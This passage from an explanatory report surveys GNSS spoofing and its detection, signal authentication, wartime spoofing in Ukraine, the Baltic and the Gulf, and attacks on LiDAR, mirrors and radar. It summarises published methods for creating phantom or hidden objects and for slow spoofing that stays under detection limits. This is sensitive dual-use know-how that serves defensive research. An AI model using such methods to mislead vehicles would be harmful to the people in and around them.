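The car's cameras could see the edge of the road too, but in the systems Shen and colleagues describe, the perception software looked only for obstacles, and the car relied on the position estimate to stay on the road. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes lane detection as a defence. If a camera detects a lane line where there should be none according to the position estimate, the two contradict each other. However, lane lines give little information about how far along the road the car is, and many roads have none.

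More general methods track how the scene moves past the camera, or match the picture to a stored map. Aldeen and colleagues report that tracking accumulates error over a long journey and works poorly in glare, fog or darkness. They add that matching avoids the accumulated error but needs an expensive map, and that a change of season can make a mapped street hard to match.

Their own detector compares manoeuvres instead of coordinates. It uses a *vision-language model*, an AI model that takes in both pictures and text. The model describes what the car is doing, such as turning right or stopping, based on the front camera and the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turn. If the model describes a right turn while the GNSS track shows a left turn, the system raises an alarm.

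The test used recordings from a car on public roads in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, with simulated spoofing added. The reported F1 score combines missed attacks and false alarms into one figure, with a maximum of 100%. Off-the-shelf models scored 23–32%, and the specially trained model scored 94–95%. The trained model detected every false turn and every case in which a parked car appeared to move. Its accuracy was 88–93% when GNSS showed a moving car as stationary. To save computing time, the system runs the model only when the other sensors suggest a change of manoeuvre, which cuts its use to 14% of the time.

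This detector does not cover a slow sideways drift, because a car drifting across its lane is still "going straight" according to both sources, so FusionRipper would probably evade it. Detecting a drift requires adding up small discrepancies over time.

Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN*, show that a fixed alarm limit can miss a large error that builds up in small steps. They compared the distance travelled according to GPS with the distance predicted from the car's speed and heading. On clean data the two never differed by more than 1.79 metres, so they set the limit there. They then simulated an attack on real driving data in about a hundred steps of 1.41 metres, each under the limit, which added up to about 141 metres.

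Their remedy sets the limit at five standard deviations from the average discrepancy. It updates the average and standard deviation as the car drives, leaving out any reading already flagged. It detected all the simulated step attacks, but steps of 1.41 metres are large, and an attacker could try much smaller ones. Each step small enough to pass would also shift the average towards the discrepancy the attack causes.

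Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, use both the size and the trend of the mismatch between GNSS and onboard motion. Their neural network receives the current mismatch, its change since the previous reading, and the change in that change. It reached F1 scores of 95% and 98% on two of three subsets of AV-GPS, a real-world driving dataset. On one subset it detected both transitions from normal driving to attack within four readings, though two examples are too few to establish a typical delay.

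Phones can make a similar comparison with hardware they already carry. Liu and Papadimitratos combine inertial readings, which are accurate for a short time, with positions from Wi-Fi and mobile networks, which are rough but do not drift. They tested the method in simulation and on Android phones under real spoofing at Jammertest 2024, an outdoor trial in Norway. At a low rate of false alarms, it detected up to three times as many attacks as the methods they compared it with. It assumes that the attacker does not falsify the Wi-Fi and mobile signals, although it can tolerate losing them for a while.

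### Drones that check one another

Drones flying in a group can also check their positions against one another. Each drone can measure its distance to the others by radio and compare it with the distance between their GNSS positions. This check would immediately reveal the kind of broadcast spoofing that makes many ships appear at one point, because drones flying 20 metres apart would seem to be in the same place.

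*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, August 2026) examines an attack that shifts every drone's position by the same amount in the same direction. If drone A is at 0 metres and drone B at 20, a common shift of 10 metres puts them at 10 and 30, still 20 metres apart. No test based only on relative positions can detect this, however precise its measurements. In the simulations, one published detector of this type flagged the attack only 1.7% of the time, less than the 5% false-alarm rate it was set to allow.

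The inertial sensors on each drone still provided evidence that its GNSS position was false. A separate monitor that compared GNSS with each drone's own motion estimate detected the drift in all 20 simulated attacks, at every speed tested, from 2 to 20 cm per second. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack. The autopilot's standard protection never raised an alarm.

A swarm that detects spoofing still has to work out where it is, so Park and Yoo give some of the drones an *anchor*, a position source independent of GNSS, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. Their method works out the swarm's shape from the measured distances, then fits that shape to the anchored drones. When GNSS was wrong by about 10 metres, the method located the other drones with a median error of 0.39 metres.

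Anchors drift too, and a patient attacker can hide inside that drift. For an anchor that drifts at up to γ, Park and Yoo derive the slowest attack their detector can catch:

v = 2γ / (1 − tₛ/T)

T is the length of the observation period and tₛ is the time the attack starts. If an anchor drifts at 1 cm per second and the attack starts a quarter of the way through the period, the limit is 2.67 cm per second. In the simulations, sensor noise raised the limit to about 4 cm per second.

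All of these results come from simulations, with no real drones or radio signals. The attack is also hard to carry out. Park and Yoo cite a proof that a spoofer can shift up to nine receivers exactly together, but they treat a perfect shift of a larger swarm as an idealised case for testing defences.

### Signed signals

Cryptography lets the receiver check who made the signal. Galileo's *Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (OSNMA) became operational on 24 July 2025. The satellites broadcast their usual orbit and clock data, followed by a short tag computed from that data with a secret key. They publish the key only afterwards, typically in the next 30-second block of the message, so a forger learns it too late to use it. The receiver then uses the key to recompute the tag, and a match shows that the data is genuine.

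Each key is also a scrambled version, or *hash*, of the key that the satellites will publish next. A receiver can hash a new key to confirm that it belongs to the series, but nobody can reverse the calculation to predict the next key.

Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a tachograph (the device that records driving hours) with OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). The requirement makes sense because drivers may have a motive to falsify the device's data. Aldeen and colleagues say that the vast majority of self-driving cars in use have receivers that cannot process such signatures.

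OSNMA proves that the message is genuine but not that it arrived on time, and a receiver computes its position from arrival times. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker can keep the authentic message and falsify only the timing of the ranging code that carries it. OSNMA requires the receiver to compare the satellites' time with its own clock, but the usual tolerance is 30 seconds. This check stops old recordings but not a signal rebroadcast live, which arrives only 33 microseconds late after a 10 km detour. The check also depends on the receiver's clock being right. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) reports tests in which commercial receivers with OSNMA accepted false positions when their clocks were wrong.

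Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service extends the protection to the ranging code by encrypting one of the satellites' signals. The receiver records short pieces of it and, once the key is public, checks that they contain the right code. Internal testing began on 3 December 2025, and the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* gives 2026 as the target for encrypting the signal on all but three of the satellites.

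GPS has no equivalent for civilians yet. The leading candidate is *Chimera*, short for Chips Message Robust Authentication, which hides small secret marks in the ranging code. *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package* (Cole and Shah, 2026) describes two ways of delivering the key that reveals where the marks should have been. A receiver can wait minutes for the key to come from the satellites or get it within seconds over the internet. The faster service suits a moving vehicle better, but only while the vehicle has a connection.

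Chimera is an experiment aboard NTS-3, a test satellite that the US Air Force launched in August 2025. As of August 2026, adapting it for GPS was only a proposal. Hansen and Skalski outline two ways to authenticate GPS. One is to authenticate both the data and the ranging in the newer civil signals, which requires changing the satellites. The other is to send proof that the existing messages are authentic through a separate channel, which needs no new satellites but would leave the timing unprotected. There are also plans for Galileo to carry authentication for GPS messages.

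Even an authenticated ranging code does not rule out meaconing, because the rebroadcast signal still carries the secret marks. To detect meaconing, a receiver still needs a steady clock, a check on the signal's direction or another sensor.

### Navigating without satellites

After detecting spoofing, a vehicle can navigate with its inertial sensors for a short time. It then needs outside references that the spoofer does not control.

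*Terrain matching*, which cruise missiles have used since the Cold War, measures the height of the ground along the flight path and matches it against a stored elevation map. It helps little over the sea or a flat plain. Visual matching compares a downward camera picture with stored images and works over flat land with visible features, but not in cloud. In Park and Yoo's simulation, camera tracking was accurate to about 6 cm within roughly 4 metres of the landmarks but failed beyond that range.

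A vehicle can also check its position against *signals of opportunity*, radio transmissions meant for something other than navigation. Phone masts, for example, send regular timing signals that are far stronger than those of GNSS. A receiver that knows where the masts are can estimate its distance from them, although it also has to work out the errors in their clocks. In a test during deliberate GPS jamming at Edwards Air Force Base in California, a vehicle from the laboratory of Zak Kassas, an engineer at Ohio State University, navigated by phone signals alone with an error of a few metres. Khalife, Neinavaie and Kassas (2022) tracked six of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites for 800 seconds and used their signals to locate an antenna of known altitude to within 7.7 metres horizontally.

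The method depends on phone masts, which are few at sea and may be destroyed or jammed near a front line. For now, it also needs special receivers. Liu and Papadimitratos note that such systems are very accurate on custom hardware, but that ordinary phones do not give apps most of the measurements these systems rely on.

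## What has navigation spoofing done in Ukraine, the Gulf and northern Europe?

Researchers running an experiment know what signal they sent and where the vehicle really was, but in a war the side that transmits usually keeps both secret. Many of the published figures come from companies or military units with a system to promote. Bystanders often supply better evidence. In Belarus, for example, a monitoring group counted stray drones crossing the border, and in the Gulf, ships broadcast false positions that showed them moving across airports.

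### Russian drones over Belarus

One of Russia's main weapons against Ukrainian cities is the Shahed, an Iranian drone that Russia also builds under the name Geran. Most Gerans fly to pre-programmed coordinates without human control, according to the website Nordsint, so a spoofer only has to deceive a simple autopilot.

In the autumn of 2024, Ukraine began to list many more drones as "lost", meaning they had neither been shot down nor reached a target. Vakulina's *Lost and spoofed* reports that 23 of 105 drones (22%) went missing in an attack on 2 October, and 50 of 110 (45%) in one two months later. Vakulina attributes part of the rise to Pokrova, a Ukrainian electronic defence system.

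"Lost" is an imprecise measure of spoofing, because the Russian salvos included decoys, and a decoy that ran out of fuel over a field could also count as lost. The Belarusian Hajun Project, an independent monitoring group, used a more specific measure and counted the drones that crossed into Belarus: 9 in July 2024, 12 in August, 27 in September, 49 in October and 151 in November. All but three of the November drones were Shaheds. President Zelensky said that Russia launched over 2,500 Shahed-type drones that month, so roughly 6% of them ended up over Belarus. The group believes that more crashed there than it knows of, because the authorities suppress reports. The authorities detained one homeowner whose security camera had filmed a drone coming down.

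Russia had no reason to send armed drones over its ally Belarus, which scrambled fighter jets to meet some of them. The flights are therefore good evidence that something diverted the drones, though they do not prove what. John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks it was spoofing. The drones carried an antenna system called Kometa to resist jamming, and in his view the false signals were subtle enough to get past it. He suggests that so many went to Belarus because operators shift the false position gradually, and a gentle change of course leads there more easily than back to Russia.

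### What Lima's makers claim

Lima, a newer system, has had far more publicity. The Ukrainian company Cascade Systems built the first versions in 2022, and Ukraine's armed forces have used the system since July 2024. It combines jamming with spoofing, and some of its false signals make a receiver calculate its position as Lima, Peru, more than 12,000 km from Kyiv.

Nearly every figure for Lima's success comes from Cascade or from the Night Watch, a military unit that operates the stations. The two sources are not independent. *Ukraine's latest defense against Russian missiles* (Melkozerova, 2026), a Politico article, identifies the unit's commander, call sign Alchemist, as one of Lima's developers. The table lists the main claims from that article, *Ukrainian electronic warfare system Lima has downed 26 Kinzhal missiles* (Hubina, 2026), and the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved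 its Russian Kinzhal missile problem*.

| Claim | Period | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 58 of 59 Kinzhal missiles aimed at protected sites failed to hit them | not given | Night Watch |
| 58 Kinzhals stopped in total, 26 of them in early 2026 | summer 2025 to March 2026 | Cascade |
| 20,500 Shahed drones jammed | 18 months to May 2026 | Cascade |
| 33 cruise missiles and over 10,000 drones diverted | January to March 2026 | Cascade |
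| Over 98% of guided bombs brought down in the areas covered | not given | Cascade |

The boldest claim is the Cascade unit's claim of success against 58 of 59 Kinzhals, air-launched missiles that Russia promotes as hypersonic. The figure covers only missiles aimed at sites the unit protects, not the whole country. Maksym Skoretskyi repeated it to the Kyiv Independent, but as head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's land forces, he is hardly an independent source. The Air Force had counted only 86 Kinzhals in four years by 24 February 2026, so 58 since the previous summer would be a surprisingly large share of the total.

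For comparison, *Iskander*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, counts 939 Kinzhals and similar Iskander missiles fired up to 24 October 2025, of which Ukraine intercepted 227, or 24%. The two rates measure different things, because interception destroys a missile and Lima makes it miss. *Can Ukraine Jam Russian Ballistic Missiles?*, an independent analysis from Missile Matters, points out that "downed" probably means only that the missile became too inaccurate to be useful.

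Melkozerova estimates that a weapon left with only its inertial sensors misses by about 2 km for every 100 km travelled. Ballistic missiles should be much more accurate, partly because they fly for only a few minutes. Missile Matters cites an estimate that half of the export-version Iskanders fired at a range of 300 km with inertial guidance alone would land within about 200 metres of the target. With satellite corrections, modern missiles of this type can strike within 5 to 10 metres.

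Alchemist says recent Iskander strikes have missed by 100 metres to over a kilometre, compared with 10 metres before. Jamming alone could explain much of that range. He also claims to send missiles several kilometres away into a field, which would require a missile to accept a false position or carry very poor inertial sensors. Missile Matters concludes that electronic defence against ballistic missiles is feasible, but that open sources do not show whether Ukraine has achieved it.

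An autopilot that rejects sudden jumps in position would ignore a false location in Peru, 12,000 km away, so the counterfeit signal would work much like jamming. An autopilot without this check would accept the jump and turn sharply. Il Post's *Il sistema ucraino che fa credere a droni e missili russi* (2026) reports that, according to Cascade and Ukrainian soldiers, some weapons change course so suddenly that they break up in the air. It adds that international media have not verified Lima's successes.

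### Cheap stations, intact warheads

Lima's appeal is partly its price. One station costs up to 3 million hryvnia, which Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones* converts to $68,000 and Melkozerova to €58,000. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new air defense system convinces Russian missiles they are in Peru* puts this in its headline at one percent of the cost of a Patriot. That is about right for one station against one Patriot interceptor missile, but Cascade estimates that a major city needs 30 to 100 stations. A hundred would cost up to €5.8 million, slightly more than one interceptor, though the stations are reusable and interceptors are scarce. By May 2026 Cascade had delivered more than 400 stations, enough for four to thirteen large cities by its own estimate.

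Skoretskyi told Melkozerova that jammed drones and missiles "still fall and hit something". Debris from an interception also does damage, but less than an intact warhead. Whether jamming is worth the risk depends on what surrounds the target. A glide bomb that misses by 20 metres may spare a bunker, as Skoretskyi points out, but a drone that misses a power station inside a city may hit a block of flats.

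Russia responded in early 2025 with improved Kometa antennas that made existing Ukrainian systems ineffective, including the first versions of Lima. Cascade's engineers needed three months to produce a new version. More recently, Russia has fitted Gerans with cameras that compare the ground with stored map images, as Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*. Spoofing doesn't work against this kind of navigation.

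Drone attacks on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 killed at least nine people and injured 49. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the president on defence technology, wrote that one electronic "dome" protected the capital against GPS-guided drones and another against radio-controlled drones. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, he says that autonomously guided drones were now hitting the city practically "at random". Electronic warfare can neither shoot these drones down nor redirect them, he says in Stanovych (2026), *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*. His account carries some weight because a government adviser has little reason to understate his own side's defences. It also means that navigation spoofing no longer deceives the drones that are closest to being AI systems.

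Some effects are easier to verify because they appear on a map. Officers of a Ukrainian territorial defence brigade showed Laichter and Moroziuk (*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, 2026) the tracks of Russian drones before and after their unit set up an electronic warfare station. Afterwards the drones avoided the area. A detour uses fuel, which shortens a drone's range even if the drone isn't brought down. The officers also use "spoofing" for sending false commands over a drone's radio link, a different technique that imitates the drone's operator rather than satellite signals. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst at RUSI, told Laichter and Moroziuk that any advantage in electronic warfare is temporary.

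### "Lima'd" in Kyiv

Lima also affects every phone and car within range. When it is on, taxi apps in Kyiv route trips between two districts through South America, and users of dating apps in Peru are matched with Ukrainians. Il Post reports that Kyiv residents now use "Lima" as a verb for this, and that many have gone back to paper maps. Ukraine's General Staff had already warned in 2024 that phone clocks might show the wrong time, and advised people to turn off automatic time updates.

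In these cases, users do not believe the false position that their apps accept. *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026), from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), reproduces the opening of a New York Times report about Cascade, which makes spoofing equipment. A Cascade spokesman leading journalists to the company's antennas has to pull over because his car's navigation system shows him in Peru. RNTF campaigns for backups to GPS and so has an interest in such stories, but it also warns its readers that governments spread misinformation in wartime.

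### Ukrainian drones in Finland and the Baltic states

Russia uses jamming and spoofing to protect its ports and refineries. In 2026, Ukrainian drones began to appear in NATO countries after Ukraine increased its attacks on Russia's Baltic oil ports. The drones' route north runs close to the borders of Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Finland.

On 23 March a Ukrainian drone crashed near a lake in southern Lithuania, probably during an attack on the Russian oil terminal at Primorsk. Two days later, one crashed in a Latvian village and another hit the chimney of a power plant at Auvere in Estonia. According to *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, Russian electronic warfare was the likely cause of all three crashes. In May a Ukrainian drone hit an empty oil tank at Rezekne in Latvia, which Meduza's *Ukrainian drones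 keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) shows in a photograph. Reuters' *Drone incursions sow fear, chaos along NATO's Baltic and Finnish borders* (2026) links the incidents to the fall of Latvia's government.

Drone incursions continued into the autumn. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that NATO scrambled jets on the night before 11 November after at least four drones entered Baltic airspace, and that people in all three Baltic states received brief alerts to take shelter.

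Ukraine apologised for the stray drones and blamed Russian interference, according to 1News' *Stray Ukrainian drones over Europe as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026). Its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, accuses Russia of diverting the drones on purpose and exploiting the incidents for propaganda. Ukraine has an obvious interest in that explanation. *Varios drones ucranianos impactaron en tres estados bálticos, ¿Rusia los redirigió?*, a report republished by Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), finds it unclear whether Russia steers the drones or merely disrupts them while defending itself, and notes that Western officials have treated the incidents as accidents. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, blames Russian defensive measures and notes that only a small number of the hundreds of drones launched towards north-western Russia have strayed.

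The drones seem more likely to have strayed by accident than to have been steered deliberately. Some targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukraine. If Ukrainian drones drift at the rate Melkozerova gives for Russian weapons, one that flew 500 km without satellite signals would be 10 km off course, far enough to cross a border close to its route. Jamming alone would be enough to cause this drift, without spoofing.

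Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Toward Finland*, relaying a report in The Telegraph, names the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad as the source of the interference. But signals at GNSS frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so a drone flying at 1,000 metres has a radio horizon of only about 130 km. The port of Ust-Luga, the probable target of the drones that hit Latvia and Estonia in March, is some 700 km from Kaliningrad, so a transmitter closer to the port is a more likely source.

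Whichever method Russia used, it affected the drones' autopilots. The drones were really there, so the people who received the alerts were not deceived.

### Ships in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours, interference had affected nearly 1,100 ships in the region, and on 7 March it affected more than 1,650, according to Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf*. Windward sells ship-tracking analysis and so benefits from concern about interference, but other trackers recorded the same trend. Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf*, based on its own tracking data, reports 655 affected ships by 2 March. Its figure is lower partly because it includes only cargo-carrying ships. Many of these ships were affected more than once, and the 1,735 events recorded in total typically lasted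 three to four hours.

These figures come from AIS, which also spreads the error. A spoofed GNSS receiver sends a false position to the ship's electronic chart and AIS transmitter. The transmitter broadcasts that position to nearby ships and coastal receivers. Tracking companies then add it to the databases that traders and insurers use to check where ships have been. One spoofed receiver can therefore mislead people who are far from the false signal and whose own equipment works properly.

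Humphreys told Scientific American that an experienced crew soon realises its displayed position is false and can navigate by radar and by eye. The greater danger comes from other ships, because a captain can't use the chart display to predict their movements when it shows hundreds of them circling in the wrong places. On a normal day, 130 to 150 vessels pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which is 21 miles wide at its narrowest point, and a large tanker needs kilometres to slow down or turn. Some crews could get a better position from a modern tablet, since many ships' receivers are about 15 years out of date, but Humphreys warns that insurers might refuse to pay for a collision if the crew had relied on unapproved equipment.

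Spoofing does not fully explain the collapse in traffic that followed. By the time of Windward's count on 7 March, missiles and drones had hit 14 tankers and an oil rig, and 11 crew members had died, so most captains had good reason to stay away even if their navigation was accurate.

Away from the strait, the false positions corrupted databases and misled their users. On 10 March, ships off the United Arab Emirates seemed to be sailing in straight lines towards Hormuz. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the tracking service MarineTraffic compared the tracks with the ships' reported headings and found that the movements had not happened. Kpler, an energy analytics firm, set up filters to remove false crossings of the strait and false port calls. Windward lists false compliance alerts among the risks, since a ship that appears to visit a sanctioned port may seem to be breaking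 sanctions. Some of this screening uses AI, so in the Gulf record, these platforms are where spoofing is most likely to have misled an AI system, although a fixed rule would make the same mistake with the same data.

### Jamming or spoofing?

Windward calls the interference jamming, while Humphreys calls it spoofing. *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), from the international shipping association BIMCO, helps ships' officers tell the two apart. The table lists the main signs.

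| Sign on the bridge | Jamming | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the display | missing or frozen | plausible but wrong |
| Number of satellites received | few or none | normal |
| Position sent by AIS | missing or marked invalid | wrong |
| Alarms | "no fix" or "position lost" | often none |

By this test, a ship whose AIS places it at an airport has been spoofed. Windward describes ships appearing on land, in circles and in zigzags across several locations, all of which fit spoofing. Lloyd's List also writes of "jamming incidents" but describes receivers that lock on to false data. Most of the disagreement is therefore about terminology, because the shipping industry often uses "jamming" for any interference. Real jamming probably occurred in the Gulf too, but it would show up less clearly in these counts, because a ship that has lost its position doesn't broadcast a false one.

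Experts also disagree about who was responsible. Humphreys is "quite certain" that it was Iran. Ramsey Faragher, chief executive of the Royal Institute of Navigation in Britain, thought it most likely that neighbouring states had switched on defences against Iranian drones, though he also suspected Iran of trying to close the strait. He based his view on where the interference was concentrated, including waters near the Emirates and Oman. Both explanations could be right if several transmitters were working at once. The zigzags would fit that if receivers were switching between false signals.

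BIMCO also describes attackers broadcasting AIS messages for nonexistent ships near a real ship's course, to make the real ship turn or change speed. This deceives the officer watching the display but leaves the ship's own GNSS position correct. Radar and a lookout will expose the fake ship.

False signals can also pull a ship off its route, as happened to the *White Rose of Drachs*. BIMCO therefore tells crews to disengage GNSS-based track control as soon as they suspect interference, and to hold a compass heading or steer by hand.

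### Airliners

Aviation totals often combine jamming with spoofing. Some of the most quoted come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) traces them to an ICAO regional safety report for January 2023 to September 2024, which recorded 36,253 events (25,756 reports of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing). Jamming reports had risen by 58% and spoofing reports by 375%. The report's rate of 0.77 events per 1,000 flights implies about 47 million flights, far too many for the Middle East alone, so the data probably covers most of the world.

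Another common figure is that spoofing affected 41,000 flights between 15 July and 15 August 2024. EconoTimes credits this to ICAO too, but it came from a workgroup of OPSGROUP, an association of pilots, dispatchers and other flight-operations staff. The workgroup estimated how many flights were affected, while ICAO counted reports of spoofing, which average only about 500 a month. If both figures are roughly right, the great majority of spoofed flights never appear in ICAO's total.

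The incidents over northern Europe in November 2026 look like jamming. On 9 November, dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and the North Sea had trouble with GPS. Seven were approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on procedures that require precise navigation, and all landed safely with help from air traffic controllers. Dutch air traffic control considers deliberate jamming plausible. In *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026), RNTF suspects Russian warships in the North Sea and says it cannot recall jamming so far west of Kaliningrad. RNTF also uses the incident to argue for eLoran, a ground-based backup to GPS that it has long promoted.

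Two large waves of interference also hit the Baltic region that month. A Finnair flight approaching Kuopio, in Finland, had to break off its landing and climb, then landed from another direction and still arrived on time. In *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, Katola (2026) reports two views on the source of the interference over Stockholm. An analyst blamed a ship in the Baltic that had switched off its AIS, while a Danish naval officer mostly blamed Russia, and both could be right if the ship was Russian.

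In both the Dutch and the Finnish cases, the navigation equipment lost a signal it needed, but the crews knew this and used another method. Nobody acted on a false position, so these incidents are very different from the false terrain warnings in EASA's bulletin.

### The rule against harmful interference

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio, prohibits harmful interference with satellite navigation. Under its Radio Regulations, harmful interference includes any that endangers a radionavigation service, so the ban covers both jamming and spoofing. The regulations also forbid false or misleading signals, such as those used in spoofing. EconoTimes notes that member states must prevent harmful interference and help one another find and stop it.

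Under Article 48 of the ITU's constitution, states may run their military radio installations as they choose, but should observe the rules on preventing interference "so far as possible". In practice, according to Scientific American, an army may jam or spoof when it sees a tactical need, provided it limits the harm to everyone else as far as it can. Israel, Russia and Ukraine have all used jamming or spoofing, and the United States jammed GPS before its operation to capture Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. The ITU has no power to fine a state that breaks the rules.

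The phrase "so far as possible" leaves room to argue about how much restraint is required. Ukraine switches Lima on only during attacks, which spares Kyiv's phones and cars for part of the day, although in recent months the alerts have sometimes lasted most of the day. A transmitter that ran day and night beside a busy shipping lane would be harder to justify. But a government must show whose transmitter it was before it can complain, and in the Gulf even the specialists named different countries as the source.

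## How are cameras, laser scanners, radars and motion sensors made to report false data?

A navigation spoofer can mislead every receiver within many kilometres. Attacks on a vehicle's other sensors usually affect one vehicle at a time, because the attacker has to aim light, radio waves or sound at a particular sensor, or place an object where the sensor will measure it. Researchers have made all the main types of sensor report false data in these ways. There is much less evidence that the false data would make a well-designed vehicle do something dangerous, and most of that evidence comes from tests on self-driving cars.

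### Laser scanners

A LiDAR fires a short laser pulse, waits for the echo and calculates the distance from the delay:

d = c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light and t is the delay. The formula divides by two because the pulse travels out and back. If an echo arrives 100 nanoseconds late, the object appears 15 metres farther away than it is. The object's direction comes from where the laser was pointing when it fired. The LiDAR repeats this measurement many thousands of times to build a *point cloud*, a three-dimensional picture made of the points where pulses hit something.

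The formula gives the right distance only if the light is an echo of the LiDAR's own pulse. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* that an ordinary receiver cannot distinguish a real echo from other laser light that arrives while it is listening.

The first published attack on a LiDAR, in 2015, caught the sensor's pulses and sent them back. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, point out that such a relay cannot create an object closer to the LiDAR than the relay is, because each pulse has to travel to the relay and back. A relay 30 metres away that holds each pulse for 100 nanoseconds creates a false object at 45 metres.

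To create a closer phantom, the attacker must predict when and where the LiDAR will fire next and send a false pulse in time. This is possible with older LiDARs, which repeat a fixed scanning pattern.

Making a laser scanner's software detect a false object takes more than a few stray points. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, fed recorded spoofing signals to Baidu Apollo, but none produced a false obstacle. A real vehicle about seven metres ahead returned many more points than the spoofed signals did, spread over a much wider angle. About 60 false points were enough when the team used patterns designed to exploit the *object detector*, the AI model that finds and labels objects in a scan. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, used up to 200 points to try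 to make a phantom car appear 5 to 8 metres ahead.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues improved the equipment until they could place more than 6,000 false points, enough to draw a car, a person or text. But of the nine LiDARs they compared, they could control the shape of the false points on only one, the VLP-16, an old model that nearly all the earlier studies had also used.

Hiding a real object takes less precision. The attacker floods the receiver with rapid pulses, and the LiDAR records false returns at random distances in place of the real echoes. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), nearly every pulse the LiDAR fires gets several false returns. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues removed over 5,000 points from an area 10 metres square, enough to hide five cars. Their method also worked on newer LiDARs. Flooding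 is a form of jamming, but it can also mislead the planning software, which treats the road as empty if the detector misses a pedestrian among the scattered points.

Radio interference can falsify LiDAR data too. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the interference can disturb the sensor's receiving circuit, internal monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts.

Some robots also use LiDAR to find their own position, by matching each scan to a map or to earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack on this kind of positioning during a robot's long-distance travel. It also introduces a score for how vulnerable scan matching is to false points. A plain corridor, for example, looks much the same along its length, so a few false points could probably shift the match more there than in a cluttered yard. Such attacks also make LiDAR map-matching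 a weaker defence against satellite-navigation spoofing.

### Mirrors

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used mirrors to mislead a LiDAR. When a pulse hits a mirror, it can bounce onto a wall and return by the same route. The LiDAR cannot detect the bend in the path, so it places the wall straight behind the mirror. If the mirror is 5 metres from the LiDAR and the wall is 4 metres from the mirror, a phantom appears 9 metres away, perhaps on an empty road. A mirror can also hide whatever is behind it by sending the pulses elsewhere.

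In a closed car park, the team put a half-metre-tall traffic cone four metres in front of a stationary test car, then stood a mirror between them. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at every mirror angle they tried, and the mapping software marked the cone's location as free. The mirror would probably also block a camera's view of the cone, so a camera could help only if its software recognised the mirror.

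In a second experiment, the team drove slowly towards a group of mirror tiles. With two tiles, the detector reported an "unknown" object. With four, it reported a car at 65% confidence, and with six, the confidence rose to 74%. Anyone in the car could see a mirror and no second vehicle.

### Radars

Most car radars transmit a *chirp*, a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two gives the distance. If the chirp rises by 30 megahertz every microsecond, an echo from an object 15 metres away arrives after 100 nanoseconds and is 3 megahertz below the frequency being transmitted. A repeater at the same distance can make an object appear at 30 metres by returning a copy of the chirp that is another 3 megahertz lower, or by delaying the copy by another 100 nanoseconds.

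Radar also measures an object's speed, from the small frequency shift that movement causes in the echo. For a typical car radar, an object approaching at 10 metres per second shifts the echo by about 5 kilohertz. A phantom whose measured distance shrinks at that rate should show the same shift, and software can reject one that doesn't. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, built a device that falsified distance and speed together, so that the phantom moved as a real vehicle would.

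*Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) describes wireless attacks that made automotive-grade radars report several moving phantom objects at chosen angles, and used noise to hide real ones. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) covers MadRadar, a system that works out an unknown radar's signal from outside and can then add, hide or shift an object. Another system in the survey misled commercial car radars from more than 100 metres away.

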